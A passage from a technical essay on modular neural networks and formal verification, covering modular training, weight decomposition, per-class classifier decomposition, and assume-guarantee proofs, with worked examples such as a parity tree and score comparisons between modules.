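where $w_{ijk}$ is the weight between two units, $d_{ijk}$ is the distance between them and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the cost. From time to time the method also swaps two units in the same layer, together with their connections, if this shortens the wiring. A swap doesn't change what the network computes, but it helps training out of arrangements that small adjustments to the weights can't improve.

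In one test, a network had to compute $x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1 + x_3)^3$. It separated into two parallel modules, one for each formula, which were visible in a drawing of the weights. Each module received only the inputs it needed, so the two meet the strict definition from 1990 if the integrating unit simply lists their outputs. The training method lowered accuracy on handwritten digits slightly, from 98.5% to 98.0%. On the formulas, it raised the error by between about a quarter and a factor of ten, though from very low levels. All the networks were tiny, and most trained on a laptop within minutes.

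A module can be visibly separate without having its own subtask. Liu and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers modulo 59 (to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 59), and it formed three separate modules. Removing any one reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The researchers compare this to a vote in which the modules correct each other's errors. An engineer verifying one of these modules would have trouble writing its contract, because all three contribute to every answer and none has to be correct on its own.

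Two later papers built on the method. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used software that looks for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a given behaviour. The software ran faster on networks trained with the method and found sparser circuits that reproduced the network's outputs more closely. This was partly because the networks had fewer active connections to search. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extended the method to networks that learn to act by trial and error. It also added automatic ways to find the modules and identify their functions, because inspecting a drawing of the network doesn't work for large networks.

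Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, found that the clusters in ordinary pretrained models were heavily interconnected, and used a training penalty to separate them. They divided a layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier into four clusters. They tested whether a cluster was sufficient for a class by switching off the other three, and whether it was necessary by switching off that cluster alone. For some classes, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient, with different clusters for "deer" and "truck". The cluster that mainly handled ships also helped with aeroplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have a pointed front.

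They also used automatic pruning to remove the parameters that a class didn't need, then counted those that remained. Without the penalty, the remaining circuit was 61% larger on average, and between 33% and 90% larger depending on the class. The penalty did not reduce overall accuracy. They then trained GPT-2 small further on Wikipedia text. With the penalty, most predictions needed only one or two of the four clusters, while without it a large fraction needed three or four.

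A smaller circuit is probably easier to understand, but Golechha and colleagues used size as a stand-in for interpretability and did not test whether people understood smaller circuits better. They measured circuit size only in their simpler models because pruning takes so much computation.

They also argue that a modular ReLU network is simpler because it has fewer combinations of units that are on and off. But they count each cluster's combinations separately and add the totals. If the clusters vary independently, any combination in one can occur with any combination in another, so the totals must be multiplied, and the network as a whole may be no simpler. As in the earlier example of a 300-unit network in ten parts, there are fewer combinations to check only if a verifier can check each cluster separately and combine the results.

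### Decomposing the weights into mechanisms

Other researchers leave training alone and try to find better parts in the finished network. Its layers, units and attention heads often do several jobs at once, and one job is often spread over many of them. Parameter decomposition therefore splits the weights themselves into a sum of simple pieces. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Each weight matrix $W$ becomes

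$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top.$$

Each piece, or subcomponent, multiplies the incoming numbers by the entries of $V_c$ and adds up the results to get one number. It then multiplies the fixed pattern $U_c$ by that number and passes on the result.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four requirements for a good decomposition. The pieces have to add up to the original weights, each piece should be as simple as possible, and each input should need as few pieces as possible. Fourth, removing any combination of the pieces an input doesn't need must leave the output unchanged. This last requirement keeps pieces that cancel each other out from being counted as unnecessary. If one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the score, so both count as necessary.

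Nobody can try every combination, so Bushnaq and colleagues tried random ones and also searched for the most damaging ones during training. A second neural network learned to predict which pieces the model needs for each input. The method produced about 10,000 active pieces, and the model used an average of 205 of them for each token. Many had a recognisable role, and the researchers traced how pieces interact when the model closes a bracket or chooses between "his" and "her". Pieces in the attention layers typically spread over several heads, so here too the functional parts didn't match the architecture's own parts. The researchers also edited some weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, in a way they could anticipate.

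The explanation leaves a lot out. With all the pieces switched on, the model predicted text almost as well as the original. With only the necessary pieces, it did about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. Removing supposedly unneeded pieces in deliberately harmful combinations did much more damage. After 20 steps of searching for the worst combination, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and the original's was 0.83, where 0 means identical. After 160 steps it was 25, which means the predictions had little in common. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good explanation doesn't need to withstand every such attack. A proof has to cover the worst case, so it would need to withstand all of them.

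Newer methods cover larger models or need less computation. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces. These pieces included the parts of a previously mapped circuit that helps the model predict which of two people a sentence will name next. Some pieces still combined several mechanisms. The targeted method decomposes only what the model uses on chosen data, so studying one behaviour takes less computation. Even so, Kimi K3 has about 40,000 times as many parameters as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

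It is also unclear how a verifier would use these pieces. Each piece is just a multiplication, so it is trivial to check alone. The hard part is working out which pieces act together, and in Bushnaq and colleagues' method another neural network predicts which ones matter. A proof that ignored the pieces predicted not to matter would need a guarantee about that network, much as a proof about experts needs one about the gating network.

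### Whether understanding shortens a proof

The most direct way to test whether understanding a network helps verify it is to compare proofs written with and without that understanding. Gross and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that output the largest number in a list and had only a single attention layer between input and output. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers using this method turn an explanation of the network into a program that takes the weights and returns an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. A good explanation gives a figure close to the true accuracy with little computation.

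Without any explanation, the program has to try every list, which would be about 16.8 million lists for four numbers between 0 and 63. The explanation is that the attention layer gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whichever number gets the most weight. A proof can then check how much more weight the layer gives one number than another, for each of 4,096 ordered pairs, and check the copying separately. The results for pairs limit what can happen in a longer list, so the proof doesn't need to run every list.

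Gross and colleagues found that more understanding led to proofs that needed less computation, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. But they could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much, even though copying is the easier part to describe in words. A module that can be described clearly may therefore still need a long proof.

This guarantee also differs from the kind verifiers usually look for. A proof that the network is right on at least 90% of lists doesn't show which lists it gets wrong. It would support a claim about how often the network fails, but not a specification that has to hold for every input.

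The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. An explanation accounts for the main pattern in the weights and leaves small remainders with no pattern. Suppose there are 100 remainders, each of which shifts a score by up to 0.1 in either direction. If they vary independently, they will mostly cancel out, and the total will almost always be below 2. But a short proof can't track them individually, so it has to allow for the worst case, in which they all push the same way and total 10. If the correct answer leads by 5, the proof fails, although the network is almost always right. More layers make the problem worse, because the errors from one become inputs to the next. The decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model may be fragile for the same reason, since thousands of pieces that hardly matter individually can do great damage when an adversary picks the worst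 combination.

Later work has moved beyond attention-only networks, but not to realistic tasks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the ReLU layer of a network that adds numbers modulo a fixed number. The layer's units together approximate an integral, the way one estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. This explanation replaces a long list of cases, based on which units are on or off, with one formula and a limit on its error. For larger models, Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how the remainders typically combine instead of bounding the worst case. That might work at a scale where proofs fail, but it would give a well-founded estimate of the network's accuracy, not a proof.

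## Cutting a trained classifier into one module per class

Software engineers have tried cutting a trained classifier into one module per class. This is more direct than looking for modules in a trained network, where researchers have to accept whatever parts training produced. Lu and Ito also divided tasks by class, but they did so before training and trained every module from scratch.

The engineers mainly wanted to make networks easier to maintain. In *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), Hridesh Rajan's laboratory says that engineers can reuse parts instead of training new networks, and that they can trace a fault to one module and replace it. The modules could also suit verification, because each is meant to do one simple job. The module for dogs, for example, should output yes for pictures of dogs and no for everything else.

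### From one network to ten modules

Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, cut 16 small image classifiers into modules. They used four datasets with ten classes each: handwritten digits, handwritten letters from A to J, Japanese characters and items of clothing. For each dataset, they trained networks with one, two, three and four hidden layers of 49 ReLU units each.

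To build the module for the digit 0, Pan and Rajan run the network on up to 1,000 training images of zeros. Whenever a unit is off, they remove its weights, which leaves roughly the weights of units that are on for all the images. They stop once fewer than a tenth of the weights into the output layer are left. The resulting module classifies every image as 0, because the weights needed to recognise other digits are gone. They therefore also run the network on images of other digits and restore the weights of units that are on for those images. Finally, they merge the nine other outputs into a single "not 0" output by averaging their weights, and merge the hidden units that contributed only to those outputs.

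All ten modules then run on each new image. If exactly one gives a positive result, its class is the prediction. If several do, or none, the prediction is the class of the module with the highest probability for its own class.

The averaging can make one module wrong even when the combined answer is right. Suppose the averaging is the only change made to the original network, which gives a handwritten 6 a score of 9 for "6", 4 for "0" and 0 for every other digit. In the module for 0, the nine other scores average 1, which is less than 4, so the module outputs "0" with a probability of 95%. The module for 6 compares 9 with an average of 0.4 and outputs "6" with a probability above 99.9%, so the combined answer is correct. But it would be impossible to prove that the module for 0 rejects every 6.

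On average, the ten modules together were 0.01 percentage points less accurate than the original network. Without one of the letter networks, where accuracy rose by 3.45 points, the average loss would be 0.24 points, which is still small.

The modules were not very separate, though. Pan and Rajan measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is 0 for two modules with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones. It averaged between 0.40 and 0.75, depending on the network. Another version of their method brought the overlap below 0.15 in 14 of the 16 networks, but accuracy in those 14 fell to between 10% and 23%. Guessing would give about 10%. The other two networks kept accuracy above 80%, but their overlap was 0.45 and 0.54.

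### What reuse and replacement cost

Pan and Rajan then combined modules in new ways without any retraining. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Modules combined | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Two from the same network | New network for those two classes | +0.03 |
| One digit and one letter | New network for those two classes | −5.36 |
| One digit and one Japanese character | New network for those two classes | −8.28 |
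| All ten digits plus A and B | New network for those 12 classes | −8.05 |
| Ten classes, one module swapped for the same class from a deeper network | The ten modules before the swap | −0.76 |
| Nine digits and one letter | New network for those ten classes | −1.62 |
| Nine digits and one Japanese character | New network for those ten classes | −5.44 |

Modules from the same network usually work well together, but some combinations do much worse than the average. The modules for T-shirts and shirts distinguished the two classes with only 52.4% accuracy, barely better than chance, while a new network reached 84.7%. These are probably the two most similar classes in the clothing dataset, so an engineer would most need the modules to be reliable there.

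Combining modules from different datasets works less well because neither module has learned to reject the other's class. The module for 3 comes from a network that was never trained on letters, so its output for a D is arbitrary. Combining the modules for 3 and D gave 54.8% accuracy, compared with 99.5% for a new network.

Replacing a module can repair a weakness in the classifier. Pan and Rajan trained a digit network on only 500 examples of the digit 5 and 6,000 of each other digit. Swapping in a module for 5 from a better network raised overall accuracy from 96.82% to 98.66%. But when nothing was wrong with the old module, a swap improved accuracy in only 10 of 40 cases, even though the new module came from a deeper network. One likely reason is that separately trained networks produce scores on different scales, so a module that recognizes its own class well can still score too high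 or too low relative to the other modules.

Replacing one of the ten modules would save only part of the verification work. Proofs about the other nine remain valid, but the final label depends on comparing all ten scores, so a verifier would have to redo that comparison.

### Other architectures

Convolutional networks are harder to cut because removing a filter weight for one position in the image removes it everywhere. In *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2021) therefore keep the filters and record which positions in each layer's output are off for a class. A verifier could treat these positions as fixed at zero, leaving fewer uncertain units.

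Pan and Rajan split nine ResNets, a common type of convolutional network, into one module per class. The networks had been trained on photographs in 10, 100 or 200 classes. Accuracy fell by 1.77 points on average, and in the worst case from 85.3% to 78.6%. One of their motivating examples is Google's photo app, which had labelled a Black woman as a gorilla. Google responded by suppressing the label. Pan and Rajan suggest replacing the gorilla module with one from a network without the fault, and they acknowledge that deleting the module would not fix the misclassification.

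In *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement*, Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to recurrent networks, with a 0.6% loss in accuracy.

In *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition*, Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki (2021) use masks on frozen weights, much as Csordás and colleagues do, but they push the modules to share as many weights as possible so that a combination of modules is smaller. When each module kept 10% of the original network's weights, the modules for two digits together needed 12.2% of those weights on average, compared with 17.5% without the pressure to share. Kingetsu and colleagues expect small modules to be easier to interpret and verify, but did not test either.

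A proof about one module still holds when modules share weights, because the weights are fixed and each module is a complete function of its input. But repairing a module by changing a shared weight changes every other module that uses that weight.

### Training a network so that it can be cut

A network's weights are easier to divide if training prepares them for it. *Modularizing while Training* (2023) introduced this idea for convolutional networks and reported that training and cutting together took 108 minutes, half as long as the existing approach. The method's masks need extra parts in every layer, which Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024) avoided in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*.

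Their method, MODA, changes only the quantity that training minimises. In simplified form, this is

$$\text{classification error} + (1 - s_{\text{same}}) + s_{\text{different}} + 0.3\,a.$$

Here $s_{\text{same}}$ is the average similarity between the units' outputs for two images of the same class, and $s_{\text{different}}$ is the same average for images of different classes. The similarity is 1 when the outputs are in the same proportions and 0 when no unit is on for both images. The last term, $a$, is the average total output of the units, so it penalises activity that the task doesn't need. Training therefore favours a small, consistent set of units for each class and different sets for different classes. After training, each module keeps the units that are on for at least 90% of its class's training images.

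The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for a version of VGG16 with about 34 million parameters. Accuracy is the average over all combinations of two to ten classes, without retraining. GradSplitter and INCITE cut networks after ordinary training.

| Method | Accuracy | Average module size | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, not cut | 95.2% | – | – |
| MODA | 94.5% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
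| GradSplitter | 94.7% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| INCITE | 73.8% | 52.0% | 51.0% |
| Modularizing while Training | 47.9% | 52.2% | 50.5% |

Sizes and overlaps are shares of the original network's weights. The comparison is a little unfair to the method in the last row, which normally retrains a combination before use. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, MODA matched the ordinary network's 78.2%, while GradSplitter fell to 47.3%.

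A MODA module for CIFAR-10 has about 900,000 weights on average, which might make it much easier to verify than the full network. But the modules share nearly all the weights in the first three convolutional layers, and less than 0.15% of those in the last three. A verifier checking the modules one at a time would do the work on the early layers ten times, unless it could save and reuse the results.

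MODA also improves replacement. When Ngo and colleagues replaced one class's module in a weak network, accuracy on that class rose by 12 points on average. After the swap, they added a calibration layer and trained it briefly to put the scores on a common scale. The layer takes in all the scores and adjusts each one, so it becomes part of the integrating unit, and any proof about the final label has to include it.

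### Why equal accuracy is not enough

If engineers replace the original network with the modules, a proof about the combined modules applies to the system in use, even if the original would have given different answers. If the original stays in use and the modules serve only to make a proof easier, the proof's relevance depends on how closely the modules' answers match the original's.

Accuracy is a poor measure of fidelity. If the original and the modules each label 90% of test images correctly, they could still disagree on as many as 20% of them, because their mistakes may fall on different images. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, add that a test set covers very little of the input space. Two classifiers with almost the same accuracy can still differ near the decision boundary, where the tiny input changes that local robustness specifications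 cover can change the label.

They therefore define a property, decompositionality, that a network has if someone can cut it into modules that meet two conditions. The first is fidelity near the boundary. Let $\hat y(x)$ be the original network's label for input $x$, and $\hat y^{\downarrow}(x)$ the label from the modules. Among inputs within a distance τ of the boundary, the two may differ with probability at most ε:

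$$\Pr\left[\hat y^{\downarrow}(x) \neq \hat y(x) \,\middle|\, x \text{ is within } \tau \text{ of the boundary}\right] \leq \varepsilon.$$

The second condition rules out trivial solutions, such as using a full copy of the network as the module for every class. If $S_i$ is the set of units in module $i$ and $S$ is the set in the whole network, every pair of modules and every single module must satisfy

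$$\frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i \cup S_j|} \leq \gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|S_i|}{|S|} \leq 1 - \eta.$$

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the modules may disagree with the original network on up to 10% of boundary inputs (ε = 0.1), two modules may have an overlap of up to 0.5 (γ = 0.5), and each module must leave out at least 30% of the units (η = 0.3). They call these conditions a contract, but the conditions compare two versions of a network and don't specify what any one module assumes or guarantees.

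### How Lee and colleagues cut a network

The SAVED method has four stages. It begins by making one copy of the network per class. The copy for class $k$ outputs two numbers, the score for class $k$ and the highest score among the other classes. This avoids the problem with averaging in Pan and Rajan's method. Nothing has been removed yet, so picking the class with the highest score gives the same label as the original network.

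Next, the method creates inputs near the boundary, using a standard attack that nudges an input until its label changes. The changed input may be well past the boundary, so the method repeatedly halves the segment between the original and changed inputs, each time keeping a half whose ends have different labels. Ten halvings shrink the gap by a factor of about 1,000.

In the third stage, the method learns a mask for each copy, using both the ordinary data and the new boundary inputs. The original weights stay frozen, as in the experiments of Csordás and colleagues, but this mask removes whole units or filter channels instead of single weights. Training rewards correct answers and penalises the number of units kept, with a target of removing half. Removing a unit can also remove an input to the next layer, so the method trims later layers to fit where necessary.

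Finally, the method combines the modules and measures disagreement, overlap and size. Finding an input's exact distance to the boundary is too hard in practice, so Lee and colleagues use the score margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. They count the 20% of inputs with the smallest margins as boundary inputs.

### Which networks passed

BERT-small, a small transformer language model, passed on DBPedia-14, a dataset of texts in 14 categories. Its modules disagreed with the original network on 5.2% of boundary inputs, and the largest overlap between two modules was 0.36. It failed on AG News, which has four categories of news article, because the modules disagreed with the original on 21% of boundary inputs, although the largest overlap was similar at 0.40.

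Lee and colleagues suggest that with fewer classes, each module has to cover a broader range of texts with the same number of units. They note that this is only a guess, because the datasets also differ in subject and vocabulary. The choice of boundary inputs may matter too, because they are always the fifth of inputs with the smallest margins, however large those margins are. If the network is confident about nearly all the DBPedia texts, many of its boundary inputs may not be close to a boundary, which would make that test easier.

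The two image classifiers, the convolutional ResNet-34 and the vision transformer DeiT-small, failed on CIFAR-10. When the method removed whole units, the modules were distinct but disagreed with the original network too often. Removing single weights could preserve its answers, but then the modules overlapped almost completely. Lee and colleagues publish only passes and failures for these networks, so readers cannot tell how close they came to passing. DeiT-small's modules disagreed with the original less than ResNet-34's did.

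Comparisons with other ways of removing weights show why the definition needs both conditions. All results below are for BERT-small on DBPedia-14, with half of each module removed.

| Method | Disagreement | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| SAVED | 0.052 | 0.36 |
| SAVED, with masks that start by favouring large weights | 0.127 | 0.92 |
| Wanda, removing single weights | 0.0097 | 0.99 |
| Wanda, removing whole units | 0.380 | 0.99 |
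| Removing units that carry little information about the label | 0.349 | 0.87 |

Wanda is a pruning method that chooses which weights to keep by their size and the activity that passes through them. It kept disagreement below 1%, but only because it chose almost the same weights for every class, so the result was in effect 14 copies of one smaller network.

The overlap of 0.36 is close to what random masks would give. If two modules each keep a random half of the units, they share about a quarter of all units and together cover about three quarters, so their overlap is about 0.33, well under the limit of 0.5. The low overlap therefore gives little evidence that BERT-small contained a separate mechanism for each class. The more informative result is that such different halves of the network could reproduce most of its answers.

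Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers store class information in separate places, while vision networks spread it out. One language model that passed one of two tests is weak evidence for this. Their failures on images don't conflict with MODA's good results, because they cut networks after ordinary training, while MODA trains networks to be cut. They propose penalising units that are active for several classes as future work, which is close to what MODA already does. Ngo and colleagues measured accuracy rather than disagreement near the boundary, so nobody knows whether their modules would pass Lee and colleagues' tests.

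### What a pass guarantees

Even on DBPedia-14, the module for class 8 disagreed with the original network on 51% of boundary inputs, compared with 7% for the median class and under 2% for the best. Lee and colleagues point out that the combined answer can still be right, because the other modules' scores can make up for the error. That is enough for reliable classification but not for checking a module alone, because a proof about the class 8 module would be very weak evidence of how the original network handles that class near the boundary.

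The guarantee is also statistical. Lee and colleagues add a margin for sampling error, using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over $n$ random samples is likely to be from the true average. At 95% confidence the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}.$$

For DBPedia-14, the margin for a sample of about 14,000 texts was 0.0115, which raises the estimated disagreement rate from 5.2% to 6.4%, well within the 10% limit. But the modules and the original classifier labeled about 700 of those texts differently, and a single disagreement would invalidate a proof that requires the two to agree. Even if they had agreed on all 14,000, the calculation would still allow disagreement on up to 1.15% of boundary inputs.

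The calculation also assumes that the texts used for measuring were not used to learn the masks. The published algorithm uses the same dataset for both. However, the sample sizes match a fifth of the standard test sets, so the researchers may have kept separate texts for the measurement.

The theorem and the experiment may also cover different inputs. Lee and colleagues sampled inputs with small score margins, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to those. Their theorem is about inputs close to the boundary, and the proof treats the two sets as the same. But an input with a margin of 5 is close to the boundary if a small change can shift the scores by 10, and an input with a margin of 0.1 can be far away if the scores hardly change in its neighbourhood. For text, the distance makes sense only for the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the network, because a word can't change by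 an arbitrarily small amount.

Another theorem extends the guarantee to all inputs. The probability that the modules and the original classifier disagree is at most ε + δ, where δ is the probability that they disagree away from the boundary. This bound is true almost by definition, and Lee and colleagues don't report a value for δ.

### The missing verification test

Lee and colleagues state in their introduction that decomposition significantly improves the scalability of verification. This is a prediction, because they did not run a verifier on the modules or the original classifier, and they report no proofs or running times. Their experiments measure disagreement, overlap, the share of units removed and how the distribution of labels changes. Later in the paper, they list the usefulness of the modules for verification as a question for future work and call the link between decomposition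 and verification a key next step.

Verifying the modules separately is reasonable in some respects. If the earlier example network with 300 uncertain ReLU units were cut into 14 modules with 150 such units each, there would be at most about $10^{46}$ cases in all, instead of $10^{90}$. That is still far too many to check one by one, but over-approximation also tends to work better on smaller networks. However, a verifier would have to process 14 modules, with seven times as many units in total as the original network, and then combine the bounds on their scores.

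BERT-small, the only network that passed, is also a poor candidate for verification. It is a transformer, and the winning tool in the 2026 verification competition struggled even with tiny transformers. Even half of BERT-small has millions of parameters. Verifiers have done better with convolutional image classifiers, but ResNet-34, the only one Lee and colleagues tested, did not pass.

A proof about the modules would not automatically apply to the original network. A verifier would also have to prove that the modules and the original network give the same label for every input the specification covers. That second proof must cover the whole original network, so it could take as much work as verifying the network directly. Engineers can avoid it by replacing the original with the modules, as Pan and Rajan intended, and accepting whatever accuracy the modules have.

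## Proving properties of the parts and combining the proofs

Even if engineers use the modules in place of the original network, proofs about the modules are still only proofs about separate parts. Software researchers get from the parts to the whole by assume-guarantee reasoning. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) writes a contract as $\langle A \rangle\, M\, \langle P \rangle$, which means that whenever component $M$ belongs to a system that satisfies the assumption $A$, the system also satisfies the property $P$. For two network modules in a row, where $M_1$ passes its output to $M_2$, the rule is

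$$\langle A \rangle\, M_1\, \langle I \rangle \;\text{ and }\; \langle I \rangle\, M_2\, \langle P \rangle \;\Longrightarrow\; \langle A \rangle\, M_2 \circ M_1\, \langle P \rangle.$$

Here $M_2 \circ M_1$ is the whole chain, and $I$ describes the values that cross the interface.

### What the argument needs

Suppose the specification of the whole network is that inputs between 0 and 10 give outputs of at most 25. Each module needs a contract. $M_1$'s contract could be that inputs between 0 and 10 give outputs between 0 and 5, and $M_2$'s that inputs between 0 and 6 give outputs of at most 20.

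A verifier then has to prove each contract for every input that its assumption allows. Testing isn't enough, because $M_1$ could violate its contract on a single untested input and send $M_2$ a value that $M_2$'s contract doesn't cover.

Every output of $M_1$ must also meet $M_2$'s assumption. Here they all do, because $M_1$'s outputs lie between 0 and 5 and $M_2$'s contract covers inputs from 0 to 6. If $M_2$'s contract covered only inputs up to 4, both contracts could still be proved, but $M_1$ could output 4.5, and the contract would not limit what $M_2$ does with that input.

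Finally, the contracts together must imply the property of the whole network. Here they guarantee an output of at most 20, which meets a specification of at most 25. If the specification required at most 15, the two proofs would not establish that, even if it were true of the network.

When all four premises hold, the conclusion follows one module at a time, and the same steps work for a chain of any length. The simple rule doesn't work for loops, where two modules' contracts each depend on the other's.

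Choosing $I$ is most of the difficulty, because it must be strict enough for the proof about $M_2$ to succeed and loose enough for the proof about $M_1$ to succeed. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) calls finding suitable assumptions the main challenge of the method. Engineers may also have to translate properties between formats, for example from a written requirement into a specification and then into a program that monitors the running system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats these translations as further steps that need checking.

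### A favourable case: parity

Suppose a network has to decide whether the number of ones among 16 bits is odd or even. A designer can build it as a tree of modules that each take two bits and output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Eight modules handle the 16 bits in pairs, four combine their results, two combine those, and one last module gives the answer. Each of the 15 modules has four possible inputs, so testing all the modules takes 60 checks. Checking the whole network directly would take $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ runs.

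The modules pass real numbers to each other, and a trained module rarely outputs exactly 0 or 1. The contract therefore allows for small errors by requiring the output to be within 0.1 of the correct bit whenever both inputs are within 0.1 of a bit. Each of the 60 checks is then a small proof instead of a single run. One proof, for example, covers every pair in which the first number is within 0.1 of 0 and the second is within 0.1 of 1.

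A module can be correct on exact bits and still not meet this contract. For inputs $a$ and $b$, a simple design outputs the distance between them, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, which is always correct for exact bits. But the inputs 1.1 and −0.1 give 1.2, so an error of 0.1 in each input becomes an error of 0.2 in the output, and the errors keep growing at later levels. With the eight inputs 0.9, 0.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 1.1 and −0.1, three levels of these modules output 0.2, but the correct answer is 1.

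Two more ReLUs solve the problem. If $z$ is the distance, the module can output

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2z - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2z - 1.5),$$

which is exactly 0 when $z$ is at most 0.25 and exactly 1 when $z$ is at least 0.75. Input errors of 0.1 move $z$ by at most 0.2, so the output is exactly right. A trained module could be slightly less accurate and still meet the contract.

Each module's output now meets the next module's assumption, so the final answer is within 0.1 of the correct one for all 65,536 patterns and for inputs up to 0.1 away from them. The number of checks grows much more slowly than the number of patterns. A 32-bit tree has 31 modules and needs 124 checks, while the number of patterns is about 4.3 billion. If all the modules have identical weights, four checks are enough for a tree of any size.

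Parity suits the method unusually well. Only one number crosses each interface, and its correct value has an exact definition, so the contracts are easy to write. No two modules at the same level share an input, so considering their outputs separately does no harm.

### When ranges are not enough

Suppose that one module receives a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and outputs two copies of it, and a second module subtracts one copy from the other. The answer is always 0. A contract that gives only the range of each output can guarantee only that both copies lie between 0 and 1. This allows the first copy to be 0 and the second to be 1, so the most that can be proved from the contract is that the second module's answer lies between −1 and 1.

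If the specification requires the answer to be within 0.5 of zero, the proof fails, even though the network's answer always stays well within that limit. Both contracts are correct, and every output of the first module meets the second's assumption, but the contracts are too weak to imply the property of the whole network. Interval arithmetic has the same weakness inside a single network, where it overestimated the range of $(x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2)$.

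Adding "the two outputs are equal" to the first module's contract repairs the proof, because the second module then provably outputs 0. An approximate relation also works: if the two outputs always lie within 0.01 of each other, the second module's output is within 0.01 of zero.

Splitting the input range is another remedy. If a verifier treats $x$ between 0 and 0.5 and $x$ between 0.5 and 1 as separate cases, the copies can differ by at most 0.5 in each, which is just enough. Ten equal pieces would lower the limit to 0.1. This works for one input, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image would create $2^{3072}$ cases.

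Relations also take more computation to track as interfaces get wider. A module with 1,000 outputs has 499,500 pairs of outputs, and a useful relation may involve more than two outputs, so the verifier has to choose which relations to keep. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) compared the two approaches for properties that relate several runs of a network. On ACAS Xu, a verifier that split cases according to how units relate to each other solved 67 problems, while two versions that split on individual units solved 9 and 12. On CIFAR-10, however, the versions that split on individual units solved more problems, so tracking relations doesn't always help.

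Until recently, the standard file format for specifications could not express properties involving several networks. Ladner and colleagues explain that a new version can. Four of the benchmarks in the 2026 competition exist only in that version. In principle, engineers could now state a relation between two modules' outputs in a form that several verifiers can read.

### Comparing scores from separate modules

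Classifiers made of one module per class have the same problem as the subtraction example. All the modules receive the same picture, and the integrating unit compares their scores, which amounts to subtracting one from another.

Suppose a verifier proves that for every slightly altered version of a cat picture, the cat module's score is at least 6 and the dog module's is at most 5. Together, the two proofs show that "cat" always wins. But suppose instead that brightening the picture raises both scores, so that the cat score is $5 + s$ and the dog score is $4 + s$, where $s$ depends on the brightness and lies between −1 and 1. "Cat" always wins by exactly 1, but bounding each score separately shows only that the cat score is between 4 and 6 and the dog score is between 3 and 5. These ranges don't rule out "dog" winning by 1.

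The relation "the cat score exceeds the dog score by 1" would make the proof work, but it can't be part of either module's contract because it concerns both. A better solution is to state each contract in terms of the shared input. A verifier can then prove separately that the cat score is at least $5 + s$ and that the dog score is at most $4 + s$. Subtracting the bounds shows that the cat score is at least 1 higher than the dog score for every picture.

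*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses bounds of this kind within a single network. (An Ising solver is hardware that searches for the best setting of many on/off variables.) For each input, the method subtracts an upper limit on a rival class's score from a lower limit on the correct class's score, which gives a lower limit on the correct class's lead. Only then does it search for the input where this limit is smallest. It replaces each unit's activation function with one step function above it and another below it. The paper proves that the resulting error in the lead shrinks in proportion to the width of the steps. Narrow enough steps therefore always settle whether the correct class beats the rival on every input considered, unless the smallest lead is exactly zero.

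Lu and Ito's modules for pairs of classes avoid the problem differently. A module that distinguishes cats from dogs compares the two classes directly, so the verifier never has to subtract two separately bounded scores.

### Cutting a network between layers

A verifier can cut an ordinary network between two layers and treat each piece as a component, even if nobody designed the pieces as modules. In *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhong, Ta and colleagues (2021) did something close to this with a tool called BBPoly.

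BBPoly builds on DeepPoly, which bounds every unit from above and below by linear formulas. To get tight numerical limits for a unit, DeepPoly starts from formulas in terms of the previous layer and substitutes backwards, one layer at a time, until they depend only on the network's inputs. It does this for every layer, so its running time grows with the square of the number of layers. BBPoly groups the layers into blocks, usually of three. After processing a block, it keeps only linear bounds on the block's last layer in terms of the block's inputs. Later calculations can then substitute across the block in one step, and the tool can delete the formulas for the layers in between.

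An example from the paper shows what this can cost. Two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, lie between −1 and 1. The block first computes $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, and then outputs $a + b$ and $a - b$. One output of the whole network is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + 1.$$

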